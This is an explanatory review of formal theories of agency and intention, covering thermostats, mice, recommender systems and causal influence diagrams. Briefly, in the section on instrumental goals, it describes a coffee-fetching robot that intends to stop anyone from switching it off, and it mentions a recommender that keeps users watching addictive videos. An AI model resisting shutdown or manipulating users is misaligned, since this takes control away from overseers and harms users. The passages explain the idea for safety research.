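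Under their formulas, the probability that a system is an agent depends on how many other goals the observer thinks it might have had. The following calculation is also not theirs. Suppose the thermostat responds correctly to five cold readings and five warm ones, in a room that the heater can warm. A device description has to cover two contexts with two possible actions each, and gives the record a probability of 1/6 × 1/6, or about 0.028. If the observer considers only one goal, holding the room near its setting, the agent description gives the record a probability of 1/11, or about 0.091, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 0.77. If she also considers that it might have the goal of making the room as hot as possible or of using as little power as possible, that probability falls to 0.52. Each of these two goals fits only half the actions, and adding a fourth goal that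 does the same lowers the probability to 0.45.

Averaging over all error rates up to 1 also has an odd result. A thermostat wired backwards, which heats a warm room and leaves a cold one unheated, gets the same 1/11 for the goal of holding the room near its setting, because with two actions, a system that always takes the wrong one is as predictable as one that always takes the right one. In the grid there are usually several wrong moves, so consistent failure is less predictable and scores worse.

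An observer could try to avoid hand-picked lists by considering every rule a computer could follow. Orseau and colleagues discuss doing this with Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives each rule a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the program that expresses it, so each extra bit halves the weight. With unlimited computing power, an observer could use this prior to learn to predict any computable behaviour almost as well as if she had known the right rule from the start.

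It also blurs the line between devices and agents. One of the programs on the observer's list is a planner, which takes a goal and works out the best actions. A planner combined with a goal is also a program, so it is among the devices too. If the planner is *c* bits long, the device description can be worse than the agent description by at most a factor of about 2^c, however long the system behaves like an agent. The size of *c* depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in planner, *c* might be only a few bits, and the two descriptions would hardly differ.

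Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior, which also penalises programs that take a long time to run. A planner is slow, so a device that contains one no longer gets a low penalty. But the agent description is still not penalised for the time its planning takes, while every device is penalised for its computing time, so almost everything may now look like an agent. They propose to compensate by lowering the weight of each goal, for example from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ), but give no reason to prefer that particular penalty. The grid-world experiments use neither prior. They show that the comparison gives sensible results for well-chosen lists, but leave open whether any general rule would choose the lists well.

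### Attributing a whole world to a policy

Orseau and colleagues assume that the observer has seen one record and knows the environment. McGregor and colleagues assume that she knows the system's whole policy, or at least has a model of it. They let her attribute any beliefs about the environment to the system, true or false. She asks in which ways she can consistently treat the system as an agent, rather than whether it is one.

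They represent the policy as what they call a transducer, which gives a probability for each possible output. After producing an output and receiving an input, it becomes another transducer, which describes how the system will behave from then on. After a cold reading, the thermostat is a transducer that is certain to switch the heater on. If the next reading is warm, it becomes one that is certain to switch it off. The die-thrower is a transducer that switches the heater on with probability 1/2 and stays the same whatever happens. The definition covers only behaviour, so two machines that behave identically are the same transducer even if their mechanisms differ.

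The world that the observer attributes to the system is also a transducer, but with the inputs and outputs reversed. It receives the system's actions and sends back sensor readings. At each step it also emits a second signal, either "success" or "nothing", which the system can't see. McGregor and colleagues call this a teleo-environment, from the Greek *telos*, a goal. The attributed goal is always to make success happen at least once, so a policy π is optimal for a teleo-environment ε if

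S(π′, ε) ≤ S(π, ε) for every policy π′,

where S is the probability that success ever occurs. If the policy is optimal, the observer may say that the system behaves as if it believed it was in that world and wanted that kind of success.

In most inverse reinforcement learning, the environment is fixed and only the goal varies. Here a teleo-environment combines an environment with a goal, so both can vary. When the thermostat heats a cold room, we could say that it wants the room warm and believes heaters warm rooms, or equally that it wants the room cold and believes heaters cool rooms. We can infer a system's goals from its behaviour only if we already know its beliefs, and we can infer its beliefs only if we already know its goals. This difficulty also underlies the impossibility results for inferring goals.

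### Every system has an interpretation

McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), gives the mathematics and defines a "doom" environment where success never occurs. Every policy is optimal there, because none can do better than any other. An observer may therefore treat the die-thrower as a perfectly rational agent in a hopeless situation.

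A more demanding test is whether some teleo-environment makes the policy the only optimal one. If so, anyone who knew the attributed beliefs and goal could work out exactly what the system would do. McGregor and colleagues prove that all deterministic policies pass this test and no others do. A random policy is a mixture of other policies, and its probability of success is the average of theirs. At least one of them must do at least as well as the average, so the random policy can't be the only optimal one.

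For a deterministic policy, one can construct a world in which only that policy is certain to succeed. At every step the world emits success with probability 3/4, but after a single action that departs from the policy, success is no longer possible. A system that follows the policy forever is certain to succeed eventually. A system that follows it for two steps and departs from it on the third has had three chances of success, so it fails with probability (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. Any other departure also leaves some chance of failure.

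In this world the thermostat heats a cold room because it believes that otherwise it will lose all hope of success. The same explanation would work for a music box or a clock. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such an attribution will rarely, if ever, help explain a real agent. They still see the theorem as a challenge to methods like that of Orseau and colleagues, because it shows that only determinism sets apart the behaviour of systems that are optimal for some task.

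I think the challenge is weaker than it sounds, since Orseau and colleagues accept from the beginning that an observer can describe every system as an agent. Their calculation depends on some goals being more plausible than others, and a world that tests for each of a million arbitrary actions would get a very low weight under any prior that favours short descriptions. But the theorem does show that the verdict depends on the observer's prior. If she allows every goal and doesn't favour simple ones, she can't tell from behaviour alone which systems are agents.

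Limits on memory change the result, because they can make random behaviour the best policy. In the absent-minded driver problem, a driver on a motorway with two identical exits wants to take the second one, but can't remember whether she has passed the first. If she always exits, she leaves too early, and if she never exits, she misses the second exit too. If she exits with probability *p* at each exit, her chance of success is *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when *p* is 1/2. Tossing a coin at each exit is therefore better than any other policy for a driver without memory. The die-thrower has the same policy. If its task were to switch the heater on once and then off, and it had neither memory nor senses, throwing a die would be the best it could do. An observer therefore has to know what else the system could have done to judge whether its random behaviour makes sense.

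### Updating as if success had not happened

If the observer attributes beliefs to a system now, she should be able to attribute sensible later beliefs to it as well. It would be odd to credit a robot with one picture of the world at noon and an unrelated one a minute later. McGregor and colleagues show that she can always keep the attributions consistent by updating the beliefs with Bayes' rule, but with an unexpected condition. She has to update on what the system did and sensed, and also on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded, even if it has. They call this value-laden filtering. (Filtering is the standard term for updating beliefs step by step about something that changes.)

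An example that is not in their papers shows why the assumption is necessary. A machine can dig for water at two sites, only one of which has any. The water is at the first site with probability 0.6 and at the second with probability 0.4, and each dig at the right site strikes water half the time. The machine has power for two digs and can't detect water. If it digs twice at the first site, it strikes water at least once with probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. If it digs once at each site, the probability is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. Digging at the first site and then moving to the second is therefore an optimal policy.

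After the first dig, the machine has sensed nothing new. If the observer updates its beliefs only on what it did and sensed, the first site keeps its probability of 0.6, and it appears that the machine should dig there again. Its move to the second site looks like a mistake. If she updates as though the first dig had failed, the probability of the first site becomes

0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 0.43,

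and the move makes sense. The machine needs to strike water only once. If it has already done so, the second dig doesn't matter, so it should choose the second dig for the case in which the first one failed.

The observer can get the same result by attributing a different goal, in which only the first strike counts as a success. This doesn't change any policy's probability of succeeding at least once, and it lets her use ordinary Bayesian updating. After the first dig, there is a 0.3 chance that the machine has already succeeded, a 0.3 chance that the water is at the first site and it missed, and a 0.4 chance that the water is at the second site. A second dig would produce the first strike with probability 0.15 at the first site and 0.2 at the second. The two attributions involve different beliefs but imply the same behaviour, so nothing the machine does could show which is right.

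According to the theorem, if a policy is optimal at the start, the updated attribution will always be one of those that fit its later behaviour. This doesn't mean that the machine computes any probabilities. The absent-minded driver is an exception to the theorem. After she has passed one exit, under the updated attribution the next exit is the right one and she ought to take it with near certainty, but she still tosses her coin.

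### Reading beliefs from internal states

The observer can narrow down the possible interpretations by looking inside the system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that she knows its internal states and how they change. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an agent must make decisions without seeing the true state of the world. It gets readings that depend on that state, chooses actions that may change it, and receives rewards that depend on the state and the action. To choose well, it needs a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state.

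Biehl and Virgo ask whether the observer can assign such a belief to each internal state so that two conditions hold. First, whenever a reading moves the system from one internal state to another, the new state's belief must be the one Bayes' rule gives. Second, the system's action in each state must be the best action for that belief. If both conditions hold, they call the system together with the decision problem an agent. A machine on its own is never an agent under this definition, because the interpretation is part of the agent.

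Biehl and Virgo build an example from a decision problem that Edward Sondik had solved in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, and a fixed formula changes it after each reading. The observer interprets the number as the probability the machine assigns to the first of two hidden states. Suppose the number is 0, which the observer interprets as certainty that the second state holds. The machine's next action leaves the two hidden states equally likely, and a reading of "1" then has a probability of 1/5 in the first state and 3/5 in the second. After that reading, Bayes' rule gives the first state a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25. The machine's formula also gives 0.25, so the interpretation is consistent with Bayes' rule at this step. Biehl and Virgo report that it is consistent at every other step too.

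The condition on updating excludes some interpretations that behaviour alone would allow. Suppose a thermostat has one internal state after any cold reading and another after any warm reading. The observer may say that it trusts its sensor completely, since a cold reading should then make it certain that the room is cold, whatever came before. She may not say that it believes the sensor is right nine times in ten and that the temperature rarely changes. With those beliefs, two cold readings in a row should make it more confident than one, but its internal state is the same in both cases.

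These conditions require the beliefs to be consistent, but not to be true. A machine might update perfectly and act optimally for a world nothing like its real surroundings. The conditions also don't usually single out one interpretation. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor showed in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021) that a system may have several, and that its dynamics alone can't determine which is correct. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) concludes that a system's model of its environment depends as much on the observer as on the system.

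### Whether the approach proves too much

If an observer can interpret everything as an agent, doing so may seem to teach her nothing, just as a thermometer that showed a fever in every patient would be useless. By such an indiscriminate standard, even a doomed die-thrower counts as rational.

McGregor and colleagues reply that they never meant to sort systems into agents and non-agents. Following Dennett, they hold that an observer chooses to take the intentional stance, and they add that the observer also chooses how to apply it. They therefore see the variety of interpretations as a strength. Even if a thermostat is not truly an agent, they think a theory of the sense in which it behaves like one is useful.

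This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it means giving up on an operational definition of agency. An observer can use the framework to check whether a particular attribution fits a policy, and to keep it consistent as the system acts, but not to judge whether the attribution is any good. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge leaving out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others, and they suspect that the missing part has to do with limited memory and computing power. Their attributions also leave out the form in which a system holds a belief. A person may believe that there are seven biscuits in a jar without believing that the square of their number is 49, but both beliefs describe the same world, so the framework treats them as the same.

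Orseau and colleagues judge whether attributing a goal is productive by comparing predictions and giving some goals less weight than others. This works well for AlphaGo's policy network, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than the list of numbers that defines the network or a description of a world that tests for every move it would make. The thermostat's whole policy fits into two lines. The rule, the goal of a steady temperature and a world that tests for exactly those two responses all have descriptions of about the same length, so we can't choose between them by preferring shorter descriptions.

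## Finding agents by changing what their actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. Nobody thinks a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is trying to stop the water, but watching the rock can't establish this, because it does just what a well-chosen plug would do. If the pipe were wider, a plumber would fetch a bigger plug, whereas the rock would stay the same size.

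In their 2023 paper in *Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that their definition avoids two problems with the method of Orseau and colleagues, which considers only what a system actually does. That method might count the rock as an agent, because a goal describes the rock's behaviour well. It also struggles when a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, as it did with the thermostat, because the policy is already so short. Even a system with two options can adapt, and an experimenter can test whether it does.

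### Causal graphs and mechanism variables

A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if setting the first from outside changes the second while everything else stays fixed. In an influence diagram, some variables are decisions, drawn as squares, some are utilities, drawn as diamonds, and the rest are chance variables, drawn as circles. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) defines a causal influence diagram as one in which every arrow stands for a causal relationship. Researchers use these diagrams to work out what a system has an incentive to observe or control, but they usually assume they know which variables are decisions. Kenton and colleagues want to identify the decisions by experiment.

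The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its position (X) matches its choice with probability *p* = 0.75, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The utility (U) is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The causal graph is D → X → U.

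Kenton and colleagues then give each variable a mechanism variable, which represents how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the floor, *p*, the mechanism of U is the placement of the cheese, *q*, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. Causal models usually treat mechanisms as independent, but in the resulting diagram, called a mechanised causal graph, one mechanism may affect another. If the mouse is an agent, the graph has arrows from *p* and *q* to its decision rule.

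The difference between setting a variable and setting its mechanism is clearest when the mouse runs many trials. An experimenter who picks up the mouse in a single trial and puts it on the left has set X, and the mouse has no chance to adjust. If she puts down fresh ice for every trial, she has set *p*, and the mouse can learn about the change. She finds its decision rule by watching many trials after it has finished learning.

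With the original values, going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. The same calculation with other values shows when the mouse should change its rule.

| *p* (no slip) | *q* (cheese on right) | Cheese if it goes right | Cheese if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
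| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

If the cheese usually appears on the left, the mouse should go left. Making the floor a little more slippery lowers the mouse's chance of reaching the cheese but doesn't change its best choice. The mouse should set off to the right, and count on slipping left, only if it slips more than half the time. An experimenter who tried only values of *p* above 0.5 would wrongly conclude that the mouse ignores the ice.

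### The discovery procedure

The experimenter starts by testing every ordered pair of variables, including the mechanisms. To test for an arrow from W to V, she fixes all the other variables by intervention, varies W and checks whether the distribution of V changes. She repeats this for different settings of the other variables and draws the arrow if V's distribution changes in any of them. The mouse example has six variables, so she tests 30 pairs. She finds the arrows D → X and X → U, an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable, and arrows from *p* and *q* to the decision rule.

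She then works out which arrows between mechanisms are terminal, meaning that they start from something the agent cares about for its own sake. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it passes two tests:

1. When she stops W from affecting anything further along, the mechanism of V still responds to the mechanism of W.
2. When she stops V from affecting anything further along, the response disappears.

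The arrow from *q* to the decision rule passes the first test automatically, because U affects nothing else. For the second test, she could carry the mouse to a random side, regardless of which way it sets off. Once the mouse has learned that its choice makes no difference, it has no reason to respond to where the cheese usually is, so the arrow is terminal.

The arrow from *p* fails the first test because the mouse's position matters to it only as a way of getting cheese. If the mouse gets cheese at random wherever it ends up, it has no reason to care about the ice.

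Finally, she labels each variable. It is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism, and a chance variable otherwise. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent. The mouse's choice is therefore a decision, the cheese is its utility, and the mouse's position is a chance variable. In the cases of the rock and the die-throwing machine, no mechanism responds to any other, so there is no agent.

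The graph shows that the mouse's choices depend on what happens with the cheese, but the label "utility" doesn't show whether the mouse wants any. A mouse that always tried to avoid cheese would also adapt to the ice and the cheese, and would produce the same graph. To tell the two mice apart, the experimenter has to see which way each one goes.

The second test excludes variables that respond to a change for reasons other than their own effects. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system that aims to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. If engineers fit that model to past clicks, its predictions will change when people start reacting differently to recommendations. The predictions would change even if nobody used them, so they are not decisions.

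The arrow still matters because it completes a path from the way recommendations change people's opinions to the system's rule for choosing recommendations. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, and others had earlier concluded that such a system has no incentive to influence opinions. Their diagram had no mechanism variables, so it could not show that this conclusion depends on how the engineers obtained the user model.

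### When the procedure gives the right graph

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the true graph under five assumptions:

- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.
- Every agent learns of each change and responds optimally.
- An agent with several equally good rules always picks the same one, so that it doesn't switch for no reason.
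- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
- Each agent's decisions and utilities are connected to one another in the graph but not to those of other agents.

The theorem starts with a system whose true graph already marks which variables are decisions, and the fourth assumption is that nothing else adapts in the relevant way. Without the stronger assumptions, the procedure can still find decisions but may also label other variables as decisions. So the theorem shows that the experiments would reveal agents if the definition were right, but it is not independent evidence that everything that adapts is an agent.

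Responding optimally is difficult when there are several agents. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, consider two mice racing for the same piece of cheese. The best choice for each mouse depends on the other's decision rule, and the computation needed to find a solution grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Real animals and programs will often respond less than optimally.

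The fifth assumption excludes some realistic cases. In an assistance game, a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which it can learn about only from her actions. The robot and the person share a utility, so the procedure treats them as a single agent. In another example, one agent can influence its own utility only by affecting a second agent's behavior. The procedure fails to identify the first agent and labels its decision and utility as chance variables. Kenton and colleagues treat both results as errors and leave them for future work.

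### Thermostats, frozen networks and their makers

The thermostat fails this test, as it failed the belief criterion, because it doesn't adapt when someone replaces its heater with a cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't consider the device an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would probably have built the thermostat to work the other way round. The system made up of the thermostat and the process that created it therefore adapts, and counts as an agent under their definition.

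They reach the same conclusion about a program trained by reinforcement learning. Once its makers freeze its weights, it keeps following the policy that suited its training environment, even if its actions now have other effects. Retraining it in the new environment would produce a different policy. They therefore regard the training process as an agent, but in general not the policy it produces. They acknowledge that including the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they think it reveals the important fact that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

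This wider system counts as an agent too easily. A doorstop and its designer would qualify, because the designer would have made the doorstop thicker if the gap under the door had been bigger. If a plumber had chosen the rock in the pipe, the rock and the plumber would qualify too. We therefore learn almost nothing about an artefact from the fact that it and its designer form an agent. Everitt has suggested looking for "proper agents", which are agents in their own right rather than through the process that made them. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He described his thoughts on this as half-developed.

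Some networks with frozen weights also adapt. Wang's recurrent network did so on the two-step task, and *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes that language models adjust their responses to the conversation so far without their parameters changing. For example, if a user tells a language model that the command "heat" now cools the room, it can choose a different command.

Whether this is a change of policy depends on what "policy" means. If it means the full rule that gives an action for every possible history, training has fixed the model's policy, and the user's message only changes which part of it applies. But the same would be true of a mouse that learned in some fixed way from its earlier trials. To count the mouse as an agent, Kenton and colleagues have to mean by "policy" the rule it follows after it has learned about the change. By that standard, a frozen network can also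 be an agent if it can learn about the change from its inputs.

This test is more lenient than Heyes and Dickinson's because it allows time to learn. A model-free learner fails Heyes and Dickinson's devaluation test, but Kenton and colleagues would let it keep pressing for poisoned pellets until it had learned from them, and would consider only its behavior afterwards. By then it would have stopped pressing, so it would count as an agent even though it never represents what pressing leads to.

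### Choosing the variables

An experimenter must first decide which variables to include and which of them are mechanisms. In a comment on *Discovering Agents* by zac_kenton (2022), an Alignment Forum summary of the paper, Ryan Carey objects that physical systems are not naturally divided this way. He asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and how accurate an ant's belief about a coming battle must be to count as a representation of what fighting would achieve. He thinks the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than it shows how to identify them.

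Everitt agrees that the method needs the division, but replies that repetition can supply it. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between slot machines. Its rule in the second round depends on what it chose and won in the first, and its winnings depend on how the machines pay. If we leave the first round's choice and winnings out of the graph, we get a direct arrow from how the machines pay to the program's rule. Merging the two rounds then gives a mechanised graph in which the choice is a decision and the winnings are a utility. This is a good answer for slot machines and mazes, but it doesn't help with a decision made only once.

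Even with the mechanisms settled, a variable's label depends on which other variables are in the graph. In an example from the paper, a designer's blueprint determines how someone builds a thermometer, and the thermometer determines whether the reading is correct. When the graph includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is a utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer a decision. Leaving out correctness instead makes the thermometer a utility, because the designer then seems to want that kind of thermometer for its own sake.

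Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels make sense only relative to a choice of variables. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends this point to the other features of agency. In the Alignment Forum discussion, zac_kenton had no results for coarser sets of variables, but he expected that they would still show whether any agent is present, though perhaps not how many there are or which variables are decisions.

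Coarser variables would also save work. He estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, but that seems to count only the pairs of variables. In the procedure as written, the experimenter may also have to try every setting of all the other variables. With 20 variables that take two values each, there are 380 ordered pairs and, for each pair, up to 262,144 settings of the other 18 variables. The experimenter might also have to retrain a network with frozen weights for every change to its environment. Other interventions are impossible, since nobody can rerun evolution to see whether a reflex would have turned out differently. Everitt answers that the work's value is mainly conceptual and that it hardly matters whether practical algorithms exist.

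### Several parts as one agent

In reinforcement learning, an actor-critic program has a critic, which predicts the reward for each action, and an actor, which chooses the action with the highest prediction. The procedure of Kenton and colleagues identifies both as agents. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, Y, and the critic's utility is −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction matches the actual reward, R. Neither utility is the reward itself, although the program as a whole seems to pursue high reward. Kenton and colleagues also drew a simpler graph with a single agent that maximises reward, and called it accurate without explaining why.

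*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) supplies the missing argument by proving that the simpler graph is a valid abstraction of the detailed one, so corresponding interventions in the two models give the same probabilities. For example, if someone changes which action gives the highest reward, the critic in the detailed model revises its predictions and the actor follows them, while the single agent in the simpler model switches directly to the better action.

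Their definition of an agent must exclude trivial cases like the "doom" environment of McGregor and colleagues, because any variable responds optimally to a utility that never changes. They therefore call a variable a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour also differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. They prove that, under certain conditions, combining parts whose mechanisms never respond to anything cannot produce a non-trivial agent. One condition is that the coarser model keeps every distinction between the values of the variable's direct causes. The result gives some support to zac_kenton's expectation, because it limits how far a coarser description can create agents where there were none.

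Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens vote on how much pollution to allow. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. When the countries used median voting, the average error was 0.14, compared with 1.25 for a prediction that nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 5.08, slightly worse than the 4.65 of a prediction that ignored the changes in preferences. Much of that error probably comes from the random choice of citizen, which no model of a country's goals could predict. The low error for median voting is partly due to the design of the simulation, which gave countries and citizens the same form of utility function.

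## Telling an intended effect from a side effect

Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to introduce a definition of the intention with which an agent acts. Under this definition, Bob intended to get the money but not to destroy the car. He caused and foresaw both effects, so neither causation nor foresight is enough to distinguish an intended effect from a side effect.

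The experiments of Kenton and colleagues could establish that Bob is an agent who cares about money. To find out which effects of this fire he intended, an observer has to work out which were his reasons for starting it.

### Fixing an effect in advance

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes an agent by its utility function and its beliefs, which are probabilities over causal models of the world. It assumes that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. By its definition, an agent intended an action if it had at least one alternative and none had a higher expected utility.

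Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply their definition of intention to Davidson's example of a climber whose companion is hanging from his rope. The climber realises that he could save himself by letting go, and the thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say he had no alternative at that moment, so he didn't intend to let go. This is the right answer, but the definition gives it only because the person who builds the model has already decided that the climber lost control.

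One test of which effects an agent intended is to fix a variable at the value the action would give it and ask whether some other action then becomes at least as good. If it does, the agent acted in order to affect that variable. Sometimes several variables must be fixed together. Suppose Louis plants a bomb because he wants two people dead, and either death would be reason enough. He would still plant the bomb if one death were guaranteed, but not if both were. An agent therefore intends to affect a variable if the variable belongs to a set that passes the test and no smaller part of that set would pass.

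Whether an effect counts as intended depends on which other actions the observer considers. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 (worth 5 to him) and impresses his girlfriend (worth 3). The effort subtracts 1, so the job is worth 7. Compared with taking no job, he intends both effects, because staying at home would be as good only if he got both anyway. Another job would have paid the same for the same effort and pleased his parents (worth 2), for a total of 6. If the observer compares his choice only with that job, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, since he would have earned the money either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore include a reference set of alternatives in the definition, and accept that people may disagree about what belongs in it.

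An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up taking. Suppose a surgeon removes part of a patient's lung to cure cancer, and the patient dies. She intended to affect whether the patient lived, but she did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent intends only the best value it considers possible. They admit this sounds odd when success is unlikely, because someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes, rather than intends, to win the jackpot.

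Ward and colleagues object that the best possible value may be one the agent can't influence. They describe a recommender system that shows a user addictive videos because it gets utility when she watches. Sometimes she falls asleep with the app running, which is even better for the system, though it can't make her fall asleep. On the earlier definition, the system intends her to watch only when she is asleep, and not when she is awake and the videos keep her watching.

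### Guaranteeing the effect under another action

Ward and colleagues look at particular outcomes instead of variables. As a first approximation, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed. Bob intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy Alice's car, because he would still start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

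To illustrate the test, suppose the money is worth 100 to Bob, losing the garage and risking arrest are together worth −40, and doing nothing is worth 0. If he doesn't care about the car, setting the fire is worth 60. Doing nothing with the money guaranteed is worth 100, which is at least 60, so he intended to get the money. Doing nothing with the car destroyed is worth 0, which is less than 60, so he did not intend to destroy the car. In the other rows of the table, destroying the car has a different value to him.

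| Car's destruction | Starting the fire | Doing nothing, money guaranteed | Doing nothing, car destroyed | Doing nothing, both guaranteed | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 100 | Money |
| −10 | 50 | 100 | −10 | 90 | Money |
| 20 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 120 | Money |
| 50 | 110 | 100 | 50 | 150 | Money and car |

In the third row, Bob is pleased that the car burns, but this is a side effect. If he already had the money, he would not burn down his garage just to destroy the car, because its destruction is worth only 20 to him. In the last row he would, because the car's destruction is worth more than the 40 that the fire costs him. Guaranteeing only the money or only the car's destruction would not stop him there, and the verdict requires the first refinement.

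Ward and colleagues motivate this refinement with the example of a donation. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 10 and the donation costs 15, so that giving is worth 15. If one benefit is guaranteed, keeping her money is worth 10, so she still gives. If any two are guaranteed, keeping her money is worth 20, so she doesn't. Like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set that passes the test and has no smaller part that passes. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a pair, so Alice intends all three. The charity's newsletter, which she also starts to receive, is a side effect, because any set that passes with it also passes without it.

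The second refinement deals with luck. A spy uses signals to steer enemy submarines into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. If it lies to the east and a submarine goes east because of his signal, he has intentionally caused it to go east. If the signal is lost and the submarine enters the minefield after picking a direction at random, the spy did not cause that outcome, even though he wanted it.

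An observer must therefore judge an outcome separately in each setting, where a setting fixes everything that chance decides. She guarantees the outcome only in some settings, and looks for the smallest set of settings that makes another policy as good. Settings with a lost signal drop out, because the submarine does the same thing there whatever the spy does. In full, an agent following policy π intentionally caused an outcome in a setting if the outcome and the setting belong to some smallest choice of outcomes Y and settings W for which

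E(utility under π) ≤ E(utility under π′, with Y guaranteed in W),

where π′ is a policy in the reference set and Y takes the values it would have had under π.

### Means, ends and instrumental goals

A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, operate the machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished. If it were guaranteed to have beans, it would do better to skip that step and do only the rest. It therefore intends to get the beans, and for the same reason it intends to stay switched on, although it wants neither for its own sake. Safety researchers call such aims instrumental goals, and they worry that an AI system could resist being switched off even if no one gave it that goal.

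Everitt and others had earlier defined an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, an agent has this incentive over a variable if its decision's effect on the variable would matter to it even with the decision's other effects held fixed. The incentive concerns what an optimal agent could gain or lose, while an intention concerns the agent's reasons for the policy it actually chose. Ward and colleagues prove that the same graphical criterion applies to both. In a causal influence diagram, a path of arrows must lead from the agent's decision through the variable to the agent's utility.

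An observer can often use this criterion without knowing the probabilities or utilities. If Bob doesn't care about the car, no arrow leads from it to his utility, so she can rule out that he intended to destroy it. If he is sorry about the car, there is an arrow, but he still didn't intend to destroy it, as the second row of the table shows. The path is therefore necessary for intention but not sufficient. Ward and colleagues prove only that for every graph with such a path, the agent intends the outcome under some probabilities and utilities.

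The choice of variables in a model can change which effects count as intended. In the trolley problem, someone pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one man. In the loop version, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that if the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, she intends to kill him. They consider the second model appropriate for someone who can't imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him.

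A stranger problem arises when the agent also values the means for its own sake. In another of their examples, studying has a utility of −1 for a student, and good grades and the job they lead to have a utility of 10 each, so studying gives her a total of 19. Not studying would give her only 10 if the job were guaranteed, but 20 if good grades were guaranteed, because the job would follow. Grades alone therefore pass the test, so no smallest set contains the job, and by this definition she doesn't intend to get it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner repair the example by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. Ward and colleagues' definition has the same odd implication if a single utility variable covers both grades and job.

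### The agent's picture of the world

Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Both definitions imply that he did not intend this death, because they depend on his own beliefs. In his causal model, the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, and running over a stranger gets him nothing he wants.

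Ward and colleagues also prove that if an agent intentionally caused an outcome, its decision was a cause of that outcome in its own model. An agent can't intend an outcome it thinks it can't affect, so their recommender system never intends the user to watch in the settings where she falls asleep.

This account is anthropomorphic because it explains an action by what the agent believes and wants. Since it is hard to discover what an AI system believes, the account also has a behavioural version, which an observer can apply without knowing the system's utility function. The observer intervenes in the real environment to guarantee an outcome. If the system then changes its policy, it behaviourally intended that outcome, subject to the same conditions about smallest sets.

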